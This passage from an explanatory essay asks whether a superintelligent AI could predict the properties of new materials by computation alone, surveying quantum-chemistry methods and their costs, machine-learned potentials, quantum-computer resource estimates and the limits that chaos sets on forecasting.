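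This offers limited reassurance about weapons. A new weapon made of ordinary matter would be a category A invention, like transistors and antennas, and AI has already had most of its success in category A.

### Mathematics needs no laboratory

AI has gone much further in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says roughly that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be undone by other polynomial maps. The construction was hard to understand at first, but people later explained it geometrically and extended it. According to 张, Mullainathan calls the Erdős result a genuine conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions,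 although it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

These results make it hard to argue that AI reasoning is too shallow for original work. They also came in a field where the definitions supply every fact the reasoner needs and a computer can check the answer. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that software can now check a proof line by line and search systematically for counterexamples. An AI can therefore work by trial and error, making thousands of mistakes and publishing only the results that pass these checks, because each trial requires only computing.

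Physics offers no such check. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Both inferences were sensible applications of Newton's laws, and it took observation to show which was right. A much better mind might have thought of general relativity as another explanation for Mercury's orbit, but it would still have needed observations to tell which explanation was correct.

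Once the laws are known, though, design becomes more like mathematics. Zahavy doubts that language models could have found Einstein's principles, but thinks it plausible that a model could derive general relativity from those principles. Working out what known laws imply for a particular device is the same kind of task, but it may take far more computing than any proof.

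## If the laws are known, what does it cost to compute their consequences?

For a device made of ordinary matter, the most important known law is the Schrödinger equation. It governs electrons, which largely determine how atoms bond, what colour a substance has and whether it conducts electricity. An AI with unlimited computing power could use the equation to calculate the properties of a material that nobody had ever made, but with any real computer it would have to approximate them.

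### Why nobody solves the equation exactly

The equation describes a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. The squared size of that number gives the probability of finding the electrons in that arrangement. The energy depends on the electrons' motion, their attraction to the atomic nuclei and their repulsion from one another. Chemists usually want the ground state, the wavefunction with the lowest energy. Because electrons repel each other, the likely position of each one depends on the positions of all the others, so a computer can't treat them one at a time as it could if they didn't interact.

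titotal, who wrote the rebuttal about the falling apple, does calculations of this kind for a living and uses table salt to show how fast the problem grows. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 11 + 17 = 28 electrons. A coarse grid with 10 points in each of the three dimensions gives each electron 1,000 possible places, so the wavefunction has 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, entries. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are identical, so many of those entries repeat one another, but even after removing the repeats (and allowing for the two possible directions of each electron's spin) about 10⁶³ remain.

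titotal's next example contains a mistake. It gives the repeating unit of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, 1,000 electrons and therefore about 10³⁰⁰⁰ entries. The usual crystal form, rutile, has two titanium atoms and four oxygen atoms in each unit, which makes 2 × 22 + 4 × 8 = 76 electrons. The correct figure on the same grid is 10²²⁸. This changes nothing in practice, since both numbers are far out of reach.

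### The ladder of approximations

Approximate methods have to be very accurate to be useful, because chemistry depends on small differences between large energies. *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (Whitfield, Love and Aspuru-Guzik, 2012) gives the total electronic energy of a carbon atom as about 37.8 hartrees, and the energy of a carbon-hydrogen bond as only 0.16. An error of 1 per cent in the total is more than twice the bond energy. However, much of the error cancels when a chemist compares two similar arrangements of the same atoms.

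Chemists usually aim for an error of no more than 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy. The speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules have to cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five, and an error of 3 changes it by a factor of about 160.

Density functional theory (DFT) takes the least computation of the standard methods. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the electrons, or how thickly they are spread at each point in space, determines everything about the ground state. A density is easy to store because it needs only one number for each point. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Complexity Tamed by Machine Learning* explains that nobody knows the exact formula that turns a density into an energy. Physicists know most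 of its terms but have to estimate the last one, the exchange-correlation term, which covers the subtler effects that electrons have on each other. Common estimates spread electrons out too much and give wrong energies when atoms separate, even for two hydrogen atoms. Developers have also fitted some of the best estimates to known energies, so DFT calculations are often not purely first-principles.

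The computation DFT requires grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons take 1,000 times as much computation. The GW method calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron, accounting for how the other electrons rearrange in response, and its computation grows roughly as N⁴. Simple versions of GW start from a DFT calculation and inherit some of its errors.

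Coupled cluster theory starts from a simple wavefunction and adds corrections in which one, two, three or more electrons move to other orbitals at once. The computation needed for the standard version grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons require ten million times as much computation. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (Chan, 2024) says the method comes close to chemical accuracy for molecules whose electrons are not too strongly correlated. The method becomes unreliable when no single arrangement of electrons is a good starting point, as often happens when a bond is breaking.

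### How long would a band gap take?

titotal compares these costs using the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The size of the gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. Suppose that a 128-core computer takes one minute to handle 100 electrons with the simplest form of DFT, which treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform gas. If the two methods differ only in how their costs grow, GW takes 100 minutes. Larger systems then take the following times:

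| Electrons | Simplest DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The table shows that computing time can be impractically long even when it grows only as a power of N. But its absolute times are too pessimistic. Chan calls DFT-style calculations on about 1,000 atoms and 10,000 electrons routine. This is partly because computers are bigger, and partly because distant parts of a material usually have little effect on each other. Programs that exploit this can bring the growth in computing time down towards linear in N. The powers 3, 4 and 7 describe particular algorithms, and nobody has proved that a better algorithm for real materials is impossible.

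titotal also asks how long it would take to guarantee a band gap within 1 per cent for any material, and answers that no current method can do it at all. The simplest DFT often gives half the true gap or less. In a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, which titotal reproduces, quick GW calculations sometimes missed by 20 per cent or more. A costlier version was still wrong by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

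Those figures are now old. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of GW against the best current forms of DFT. The simplest GW was only slightly more accurate than the best DFT and took more computation. A more careful version overestimated band gaps by about 15 per cent. Adding a correction for how electrons screen one another removed that bias and made the results accurate enough to identify doubtful measurements. That accuracy still falls short of titotal's guarantee, because a method can expose a bad measurement without being right to 1 per cent for every material.

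### A molecule thought to be out of reach

Estimates of what ordinary computers cannot do have a poor record. The FeMo-cofactor is a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. It has so many unpaired electrons that researchers made it a standard example of a problem for future quantum computers. As late as December 2025, Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* listed it among problems that the best methods on ordinary computers could not solve.

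The following month, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the ground-state energy of the standard model of the cluster, calculated on ordinary computers. The model has 113 electrons and 152 places to put them, which allows more than 10³⁵ arrangements. The main insight was that the ground state is fairly simple, but many other fairly simple states have almost the same energy, so the difficulty is mostly in ranking them.

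The calculation began with 78,750 rough guesses, which a method that needs little computation reduced to 840. Better methods shortened the list further, and only a few candidates went through the most demanding calculations, which used both coupled cluster theory and DMRG, a method that limits how strongly different parts of the molecule can be correlated. The two methods have different weaknesses, yet their answers differed by only about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. A cautious estimate of the uncertainty is 1.25, whereas an earlier DMRG calculation was off by an estimated 63.

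The largest part of the work took about 2.8 million core-hours, equivalent to two and a half years on titotal's 128-core computer. That figure includes a good deal of extrapolation from less demanding calculations to more demanding ones. Zhai and colleagues estimate that reaching the same accuracy with DMRG directly would take about 4 billion core-hours, nearly 1,500 times as many. The reduction came from a better understanding of the problem, and it is the kind of saving that people who expect a lot from superintelligence have in mind.

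The result also has limits that matter to a designer. The standard model holds the atoms still, treats the surrounding protein as a uniform medium and leaves out most of the orbitals that electrons could occupy (each holds up to two). When Zhai and colleagues enlarged the model to 404 orbitals, they had to return to a less computationally demanding method, which can misorder states whose energies are within about 5 kilocalories per mole of each other. They also describe the ground-state energy as only the starting point for understanding how the enzyme works.

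### Seconds and grams

All the calculations so far concern atoms that stay in one place. To simulate motion, a program calculates the electrons' energy for one arrangement of the nuclei, works out the force on each nucleus, moves the nuclei slightly and repeats the process. Atoms in molecules vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating one second therefore takes about 10¹⁵ steps. At one minute per step, that would take about 1.9 billion years.

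Extra processors can shorten each step of a simulation or run many separate simulations at once, but they help less than one might expect, because each step has to start from the result of the one before.

Chan gives the example of a drug molecule attaching to a protein. How tightly it holds is often a small difference between two large, opposing effects, one from energy and one from disorder. Even on optimistic assumptions, calculating it takes about 100 nanoseconds of simulated motion, or 10⁸ steps. To finish in about a day, the computer would have to complete each step in a millisecond. At that speed, simulating one second of motion would take more than 30,000 years. Density functional theory is accurate enough for most such problems but far too slow. Chemists therefore use simpler formulas for the forces, which they fit to quantum calculations, or apply quantum mechanics only to the atoms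 nearest the drug.

The gap in size is larger still. A gram of solid material contains about 10²² atoms, roughly 10¹⁹ times as many as in a routine DFT calculation. Multiplying the world's computing power by a million would hardly help, even with a program whose running time grew only in proportion to the number of atoms.

But a designer would not try to follow every atom in a gram of material. A perfect crystal repeats itself, so a calculation on one small unit can give the density, stiffness and band gap of a piece of any size. For larger objects, engineers use coarse-graining, which replaces fine detail with averages or large-scale variables. An engineer designing a bridge uses a few numbers for the strength of steel and does not model its electrons, but those numbers come from measurements on real steel. For a new material, an AI would have to calculate them, and some, such as the load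 at which a part cracks, depend on flaws that do not repeat from one unit of the crystal to the next.

### What the hardness proofs show

A superintelligence might find algorithms that no human has thought of, but titotal warns against assuming it will, because there is a mathematical limit to how accurate any calculation can be with a given amount of computing. Such a limit does exist, though titotal agrees that nobody knows where it is.

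Complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, gives a partial answer. It sorts problems into classes such as NP, which contains problems whose answers can be checked quickly. QMA is the quantum version, in which the proposed answer is a quantum state and a quantum computer checks it. The hardest problems in QMA are called QMA-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists think even quantum computers cannot solve QMA-complete problems quickly.

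As Whitfield and colleagues explain, finding the ground-state energy of a general quantum system is QMA-complete. This holds even for simple particles that lie on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours.

Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, extended this to the unknown formula in DFT. They considered electrons hopping between points on a grid, with a separate magnetic field at each point. One can encode any QMA problem in the electrons' ground-state energy by choosing the fields. They showed that anyone with a fast, exact version of the DFT formula could calculate that energy quickly, and so solve every problem in QMA. A fast, exact form of DFT therefore almost certainly doesn't exist, for humans or for any AI.

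Real materials do not have a separately chosen magnetic field at every atom. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) proves that the chemists' own problem, without these fields, is just as hard. Its hard instances, however, depend on a special choice of the orbitals that the electrons may occupy. The paper leaves open whether the exact DFT formula is still hard to compute for the densities of ordinary ground states.

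These theorems all concern the worst case. They imply that no fast method works on every possible system, but fast methods could still work on every system a designer cares about. For example, finding the best solution in Hartree–Fock theory, an older relative of DFT, is NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as any problem in NP. Yet chemists run Hartree–Fock calculations every day, and they usually get a good answer quickly by starting from a guess based on the separate atoms.

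Computational hardness is a property of infinite families of problems, but a designer works with one material at a time. Quantum Frontiers points out that a single case cannot be computationally hard, because some fixed amount of computing is enough to solve it. That amount could still be more than anyone will ever have.

Practical evidence is more encouraging than the theorems. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) reports that tests on a set of relevant chemical problems found no sign that the computation required by good approximate methods on ordinary computers grows exponentially. It adds that growth slower than exponential does not guarantee an answer in a practical time.

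The theorems also assume that the permitted error stays tiny compared with the total energy, however large the system becomes. For a big piece of material, though, a small error per atom is often good enough. The quantum PCP conjecture, stated precisely in *The Complexity of Single-Interaction Hamiltonians* (2026), is that the general problem remains QMA-hard even when the permitted error is a fixed fraction of the natural energy scale. *Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness* (October 2026) calls it one of the major open problems in the field. A proof would strengthen the case against a universal shortcut, but it would still be a result about worst cases.

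The worst cases may not matter much in practice, because if no physical process can reach a ground state quickly, the material can't reach it quickly either. Chan argues that large systems of this kind never reach their lowest energy. Some disordered magnets, for example, settle into one of many low-energy states instead of the lowest. A designer who uses such a material doesn't need to know its ground state, but does need to know which of the other states it is in, and that depends on how it was made.

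### When is an approximation good enough?

titotal describes how chemists already make use of inexact answers. To find a material with certain properties, they might calculate one property roughly for thousands of candidates and discard 90 per cent. They apply a more expensive method to the survivors, then another, until only a few are left. Errors of 10 per cent do little harm, because the final step is to make the remaining candidates and measure them. An AI that had to succeed on the first attempt would lose that final step, so it would need either much smaller errors or a design that tolerates large ones.

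Some properties also appear only at levels of theory that require more computation. The simplest forms of DFT miss most of the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, and chemists now add a separate correction for it. For the FeMo-cofactor, most DFT studies favoured one pattern of electron spins as the ground state. The more accurate methods that Zhai and colleagues applied to the standard model of the cofactor gave a second pattern almost the same energy. Most earlier DFT work had not identified this second pattern as a low-energy state, so the DFT results alone would have given no particular reason to look for it.

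A reader who runs a molecular nanotechnology company replied to titotal that, in the company's field, simulations of chemical reactions that used little computing power had given very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. The reader argued that an AI could not tell which approximations to trust, because nobody has the measurements to check them against. Another reader answered that a superintelligence might find new regularities in existing data or prove new simplifications.

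Density functional theory (DFT) gives no reliable internal warning when it fails, and running it for longer does not help. Coupled cluster theory and the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) do approach the exact answer when given more computing time. Coupled cluster is a standard tool for molecules, even though the computing time for some versions grows as the seventh power of the system's size. An AI could therefore check a faster method against one of these without running an experiment, but only for a few dozen atoms at a time. It would then have to assume that the faster method worked equally well on the thousands of atoms in a real surface, where the more accurate methods would take too long to run.

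The amount of computing needed for extra accuracy also varies greatly from case to case, as Chan found for the nitrogen molecule. At the molecule's normal length, halving the error of a coupled cluster calculation takes roughly four times as much computing. With the bond stretched to nearly twice that length, it can take about 128 times as much. DMRG improved steadily at every length. Choosing the right method can therefore help more than using a faster computer, and a superintelligence should be good at making that choice. Whether machine learning or quantum computers could reduce the computing needed across the whole ladder of methods is a separate question.

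### What the equation leaves out

Even a perfect solution describes only the atoms someone has specified. titotal imagines being handed a block of silicon and asked for its band gap. No calculation can answer precisely without more information, because the block might be a crystal or a disordered solid, and it might be hot, squeezed or impure. Temperature alone matters at the accuracy titotal asked about. The gap in pure crystalline silicon is about 1.17 electronvolts near absolute zero and 1.12 at room temperature, a difference of 4 per cent.

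Impurities can matter far more. At room temperature, a cubic centimetre of pure silicon contains about 10¹⁰ electrons that are free to carry a current. Replacing one silicon atom in every billion with phosphorus adds about 5 × 10¹³, or 5,000 times as many. An AI could calculate the effect of each phosphorus atom very accurately, but it could not deduce from the laws of physics how many phosphorus atoms a particular block contained.

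The history of a sample matters too. Two pieces of steel with the same composition can differ greatly in hardness because one cooled quickly in water and the other cooled slowly. Their atoms obey the same equation but have settled into different arrangements.

The FeMo-cofactor calculation relied on experimental measurements. Zhai and colleagues took the positions of the atoms from X-ray measurements, and the cluster's charge and total spin from spectroscopy. A later experiment on one of the iron atoms let them rule out a family of states whose calculated energies were too close to separate. No such measurements exist for an object that nobody has made. An AI could calculate likely positions for the atoms, but it would have less to check them against.

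A designer can reduce the problem by ordering purified materials and specifying how to heat and cool them. Someone then has to measure the delivered material to check that it matches the order, but this check does not require testing the finished device.

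## How far have machine learning and quantum computers cut the cost?

A program that uses density functional theory (DFT) to follow moving atoms has to recalculate the electrons at every step. A machine-learned potential instead uses a model trained on slow quantum calculations to predict the forces between atoms quickly, so a computer can follow many more atoms for much longer.

### How a learned potential works

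One of the largest sets of training data, OMol25, comes from Meta. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it. They first generated many millions of arrangements of atoms by cutting small pieces out of proteins, attaching random molecules to metal atoms, pulling clusters apart, and pushing atoms together until they reacted. They also ran simulations with early versions of their potentials to look for arrangements that these handled badly.

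They then used DFT to calculate the energy of each arrangement and the force on each atom. The dataset contains more than 140 million calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms and covers the first 83 elements.

The next step is to train the model, which treats a molecule as a network in which each atom exchanges information with its neighbours, often those within 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres). After several rounds, the model predicts the energy of the whole arrangement. More careful designs calculate the force on an atom from how much the predicted energy changes when that atom moves slightly. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its energies and forces are close to those from DFT.

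The trained model can then replace DFT in a simulation. Because the model passes information only between nearby atoms, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, far more slowly than with standard DFT.

The OMol25 calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 45 core-hours per calculation, which is some 20 minutes on a 128-core computer. A trained potential usually needs well under a second on one graphics processor for the same number of atoms, so it is more than a thousand times faster. The gain over simpler forms of DFT is smaller, because Levine and colleagues chose an unusually demanding one. The potential also saves time only after the data have been produced, which would have taken the same 128-core computer almost 6,000 years.

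A learned potential makes each step of a simulation faster to compute but does not reduce the number of steps, so even one second of motion still takes too long to simulate.

### Where the predictions fail

Levine and colleagues tested several models on tasks that chemists care about. These are the average differences from DFT for one of the most recent, Meta's UMA-S-1.2:

| Task | Average error (kcal/mol) |
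|---|---|
| Comparing different shapes of one molecule | 0.09 |
| Moving molecules more than 6 ångströms apart | 0.74 |
| Total energy, new chemical formulas | 1.07 |
| Attraction between a small molecule and a protein | 1.54 |
| Total energy, unfamiliar reactions | 2.20 |
| Total energy, metal compounds from measured crystals | 2.78 |
| Adding or removing an electron | 4.08 |
| Changing the electrons' total spin | 5.69 |

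The first two results are within chemical accuracy (1 kilocalorie per mole), and the third is close to it. The last is far worse, since an error of 5.69 kilocalories per mole in a reaction barrier would make the predicted reaction rate wrong by a factor of about 15,000 at room temperature. Unfamiliar reactions are also harder than the table shows. A simulation of moving atoms depends on the forces between them, and the model's errors in those forces are almost seven times as large for unfamiliar reactions as for new formulas.

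Some of these weaknesses are shrinking fast. The error for separated molecules was 4.49 in the previous version of the model, six times what it is now. The spin error fell more slowly, from 8.51 to 5.69, and Levine and colleagues think that larger models alone will not fix it. Many models also cannot represent any direct effect between atoms more than 6 ångströms apart, so the predicted energy can jump as atoms cross that limit.

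Tests of unfamiliar cases matter most to someone designing a new device. Developers have usually tested potentials on new positions of the molecules they trained on, which is a fairly easy test. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) introduces a harder one, in which the test molecules differ from the training molecules but a good model should in principle be able to generalise to them.

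Other groups are widening the range of the training data. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) adds more than 27 million molecular crystal structures, though they contain only 12 elements. *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning* (2026) presents a potential covering 102 elements, including the heavy radioactive ones that OMol25 leaves out.

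The errors in the table are all measured against DFT, which has errors of its own. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted average error of 3.23 kilocalories per mole for the form of DFT behind OMol25, and 7.25 for the simpler form behind the 102-element potential. Both figures are for GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical tests. A potential that copied either form perfectly would copy its errors too. In 2023, titotal expected machine learning to extend DFT to larger systems without making it more accurate, and that is still right for potentials trained on DFT.

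AlphaFold 2 avoided this limit by learning from measurements. Simulating how a protein folds is so slow that in 2011, even with a purpose-built supercomputer, D. E. Shaw Research managed it for only 12 small proteins, none with more than 80 amino acids. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of much larger proteins without simulating the folding. It learned to do this from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and from the sequences of related proteins. Yudkowsky is right that solving the problem did not take planet-sized computers, but the solution relied partly on past experiments. No similar archive exists for a kind of machine that nobody has built. A predicted shape also leaves out much of what a designer needs to know, such as how the protein conducts electricity.

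### Better accuracy as well as speed

Microsoft's Skala model is designed to reduce the error in DFT itself. It replaces the exchange-correlation term, the part of the theory that physicists have to estimate, with a small neural network of about 385,000 parameters, and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. The network takes in the electron density and related quantities on a grid of points around each atom, and learns how distant points affect one another.

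Luise and colleagues trained Skala on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from methods as accurate as coupled cluster theory. They removed any molecule of more than two atoms that matched one in their two main tests. The current version, Skala-1.1, has an error of 2.80 on GMTKN55, compared with 3.23 for the best of the widely used alternatives they tested, and it came first on 32 of the 55 sets. Its average error in predicting the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms was 0.92 on the 183 molecules with fairly simple electron arrangements and 1.23 on all 200.

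Those alternatives are hybrid functionals, which gain accuracy by adding a computationally demanding ingredient from Hartree–Fock theory. The exchange-correlation step takes three to six times as much computation with a hybrid as with Skala. Another neural-network functional has reached 2.47 on GMTKN55, but its developers trained it on parts of the benchmark.

Work on the exchange-correlation term has now made machine learning more accurate for many molecules, which answers much of titotal's doubt. In 2023 titotal wrote that machine learning was giving speed-ups but not better accuracy, and quoted a former supervisor who considered it "almost entirely overhyped", though titotal allowed that such work might change this. Machine learning still needs a great deal of data, but Skala's data came mostly from calculations, so an AI with enough computing power could produce more without a laboratory.

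But Skala's accuracy is uneven. Its error is 12.68 on a set of tests for a common fault in DFT, in which an electron wrongly repels itself. On different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms its error is 8.16, compared with 2.40 for an older hybrid. Skala has had little training on transition metals such as iron, where it only matches established methods. Luise and colleagues see strongly correlated electrons as a key challenge, because accurate training data for them are hard to calculate. GMTKN55 consists of molecules, so the results do not show whether the band gap of any solid can be predicted to within 1 per cent, which was titotal's question.

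A neural-network wavefunction needs no training data. The network takes the positions of all the electrons and returns the value of the wavefunction for those positions. A program samples many positions, estimates the average energy, and adjusts the network to lower it. This works because, by the variational principle, no trial wavefunction can have an average energy below that of the true ground state. FermiNet, which researchers at DeepMind and Imperial College London introduced in 2019, was more accurate than coupled cluster theory for a nitrogen molecule with a stretched bond. But the largest molecule in that work had only 30 electrons, and each molecule required training a new network.

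The same principle can expose mistakes in other calculations. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) checked energies published for models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. Those energies were calculated with DMRG, one of the methods that Zhai and colleagues used on the FeMo-cofactor. In the worst case, another method found a state about 20 kilocalories per mole lower, so the published energy could not have been that of the ground state. Koh and colleagues also showed that DMRG can pass strict convergence tests and still settle on the wrong state. An AI should therefore be wary of relying on a single method, but here a second calculation revealed the error without an experiment.

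### What a quantum computer would change

An ordinary computer would need more than 10³⁵ numbers to store the full wavefunction of the standard FeMo-cofactor model. A quantum computer could hold it in 152 qubits, one for each place an electron could occupy, because qubits can represent combinations of many arrangements at once. The usual method, phase estimation, starts with a guess at the ground state and simulates how the molecule would change over time. A state of definite energy cycles at a rate that depends on its energy. Extra qubits record how far it has cycled, which gives the energy.

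Each run finds the ground state only with a certain probability, which depends on how closely the guess resembles that state. The resemblance differed by a factor of more than ten billion between guesses based on the right and wrong DMRG solutions for cytochrome P450. A quantum computer would therefore still need good calculations from ordinary computers.

Real qubits also make frequent errors, so a machine must combine many physical qubits into each reliable logical qubit. Better algorithms have greatly reduced the number of operations required. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) shows estimates for a smaller FeMo-cofactor model falling from about 10¹⁵ of the most demanding operations to 3.4 × 10⁸, roughly three million times fewer, though the lower estimate requires ten times as many logical qubits.

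Estimates of the hardware needed still vary greatly. Three from 2026 concern the standard model. Koh and colleagues assume a trapped-ion machine. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* packs a well-known error-correcting code more tightly. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues assume cat qubits, a design that makes one of the two main kinds of error very rare.

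| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 6.1 to 15.7 million | 1.4 days |
| *A Denser Planar Surface Code* | 167,000 | under a month |
| Kroell and colleagues | 7,462 | 3.3 days |

The lowest figure depends on the optimistic assumption that the rare kind of error occurs at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶. It comes from Kroell and colleagues, who work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits. If the rate is 10⁻¹¹, the requirement for the smaller model rises from 6,808 qubits to about 12,100.

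Machines in 2026 are much smaller. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and makes an error in about one of every 1,300 two-qubit operations. *Molecular energies from sparse quantum prolate diagonalization on a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2026) reports that Helios calculated an energy for a pair of amino acids to within chemical accuracy, but the calculation covered only two electrons, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. With error correction, Helios has reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, as Hughes (2026) reports in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. A calculation with hundreds of millions of operations would need an even lower rate.

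IBM (2026) announced that a team had modelled a protein of 12,635 atoms with quantum computers. The quantum processor cannot have held the whole protein at once, because representing all its electrons would take tens of thousands of qubits even in a crude model. *Ground State Energy via Adiabatic Evolution and Phase Measurement* (Nützel, 2025) describes an experiment that left ordinary computers only tasks that would stay manageable for larger molecules. The molecule it used had three hydrogen nuclei and two electrons. The result improved on Hartree–Fock theory but missed chemical accuracy, mainly because qubits leaked out of the states that the computer uses.

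titotal predicted in 2023 that quantum computers would do nothing useful for many years. For chemistry that still holds, although the estimates have fallen so far that the remaining wait may be shorter than titotal expected.

Ordinary computers have also become harder for quantum computers to beat. Koh and colleagues compared costs for seven difficult molecules, optimistically assuming that a large quantum computer would cost 7,000 dollars an hour. Ordinary computers were cheaper for six of them. For the FeMo-cofactor, which computer was cheaper depended on the classical method used. Kroell and colleagues no longer treat the FeMo-cofactor as a demonstration of quantum advantage. They estimate that the calculation by Zhai and colleagues would ideally take less than a minute on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. That calculation relied on extrapolation and has no formal error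 bound, but they estimate that it would take only about 23 hours without extrapolation.

### Training data from quantum computers

A quantum computer might be more useful for generating an AI's training data than for answering each question directly. Quantum Frontiers argues that AI may be unable to predict the properties of some materials mainly because it lacks accurate examples. Physical experiments are often too slow and unreliable to supply enough, so quantum computers may be the only practical source. The trained AI could run on ordinary hardware, because a material's properties tend to vary smoothly with its parameters.

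Skala gives this idea some support. It was trained on accurate calculations and has already improved on older methods, and it most needs better data on strongly correlated electrons. But producing that data would take a long time. Koh and colleagues estimate that calculating one example, a small cluster of iron and sulphur, would take about half an hour on a quantum computer with over four million qubits, and this is one of the easier cases. At that rate, 400,000 examples would take one machine about 23 years and cost 1.4 billion dollars at their optimistic price. A model might need far fewer examples, and a designer interested in only one family of materials certainly would.

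Quantum Frontiers also considers whether some quantum behaviour is too complex for an ordinary computer to predict even after training. This would block AI only if a measurable property were hard to calculate in typical cases as well as the worst ones. Google has demonstrated such a property on a quantum processor, but in random circuits that its researchers constructed, and no one knows how common such properties are in nature. An AI would have to use a quantum computer each time it predicted one.

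Quantum Frontiers points out that any useful prediction must be possible to confirm in the physical world. Confirming it takes an experiment, such as making a predicted superconductor and testing whether it works.

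## Do chaos and irreducible computation put outcomes beyond any intelligence?

Some sceptics argue that certain outcomes would stay unpredictable however much computing power an AI had, even though machine learning and quantum computers make calculations faster. Their argument rests partly on chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially even though the system follows fixed laws. It also rests on computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find a process's outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes.

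### Twelve bounces

In a chaotic system, an initial error δ₀ grows after a time t to about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. If a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches a size Δ, it stays useful for a time

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because T depends only on the logarithm of the initial error, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same fixed amount of time.

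Jeffrey Heninger analysed a simplified game of pinball for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the surface faces in slightly different directions where the two balls hit it, and these directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. After the bounce, the balls' paths diverge by twice this angle, so the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart when they reach the next disk. A small error in the ball's position therefore grows by a factor of at least 2L/R, or 5, with every bounce.

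If the error starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, over 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit the next disk in the centre, the other would miss it.

Better aim helps very little. A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict the ball's path for three or four bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, would add only eight or nine more.

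For an 80-gram pinball moving at a metre per second, the quantum limit on precision is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, not an atom's width as Heninger thinks. The correction makes little difference, because a starting error ten million times smaller gives only ten more predictable bounces, and the thermal motion of atoms on the surfaces would spoil the aim before then.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

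The atmosphere is the best-studied chaotic system. According to *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, forecasts for the regions between the tropics and the poles are currently useful for about ten days, and cutting the uncertainty in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend that by up to five days. Kerry Emanuel, who worked on that research, told Penn State that the limit is around two weeks.

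Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, took 12 real weather cases and reduced the uncertainty in the starting data in steps, to a thousandth of its present size. They estimate that perfect starting data would extend forecasts by four or five days, and that removing the first 90 per cent of the uncertainty would provide nearly all of this gain.

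The pinball formula would predict a steady gain from each further improvement. In the atmosphere, the gains shrink because errors in small features, such as storm clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. As a simplified illustration, suppose an error takes one day to spread from features of a certain size to features twice as large, and that the previous doubling took half a day, the one before that a quarter of a day, and so on. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, never exceeds two days, however small the error was at the start.

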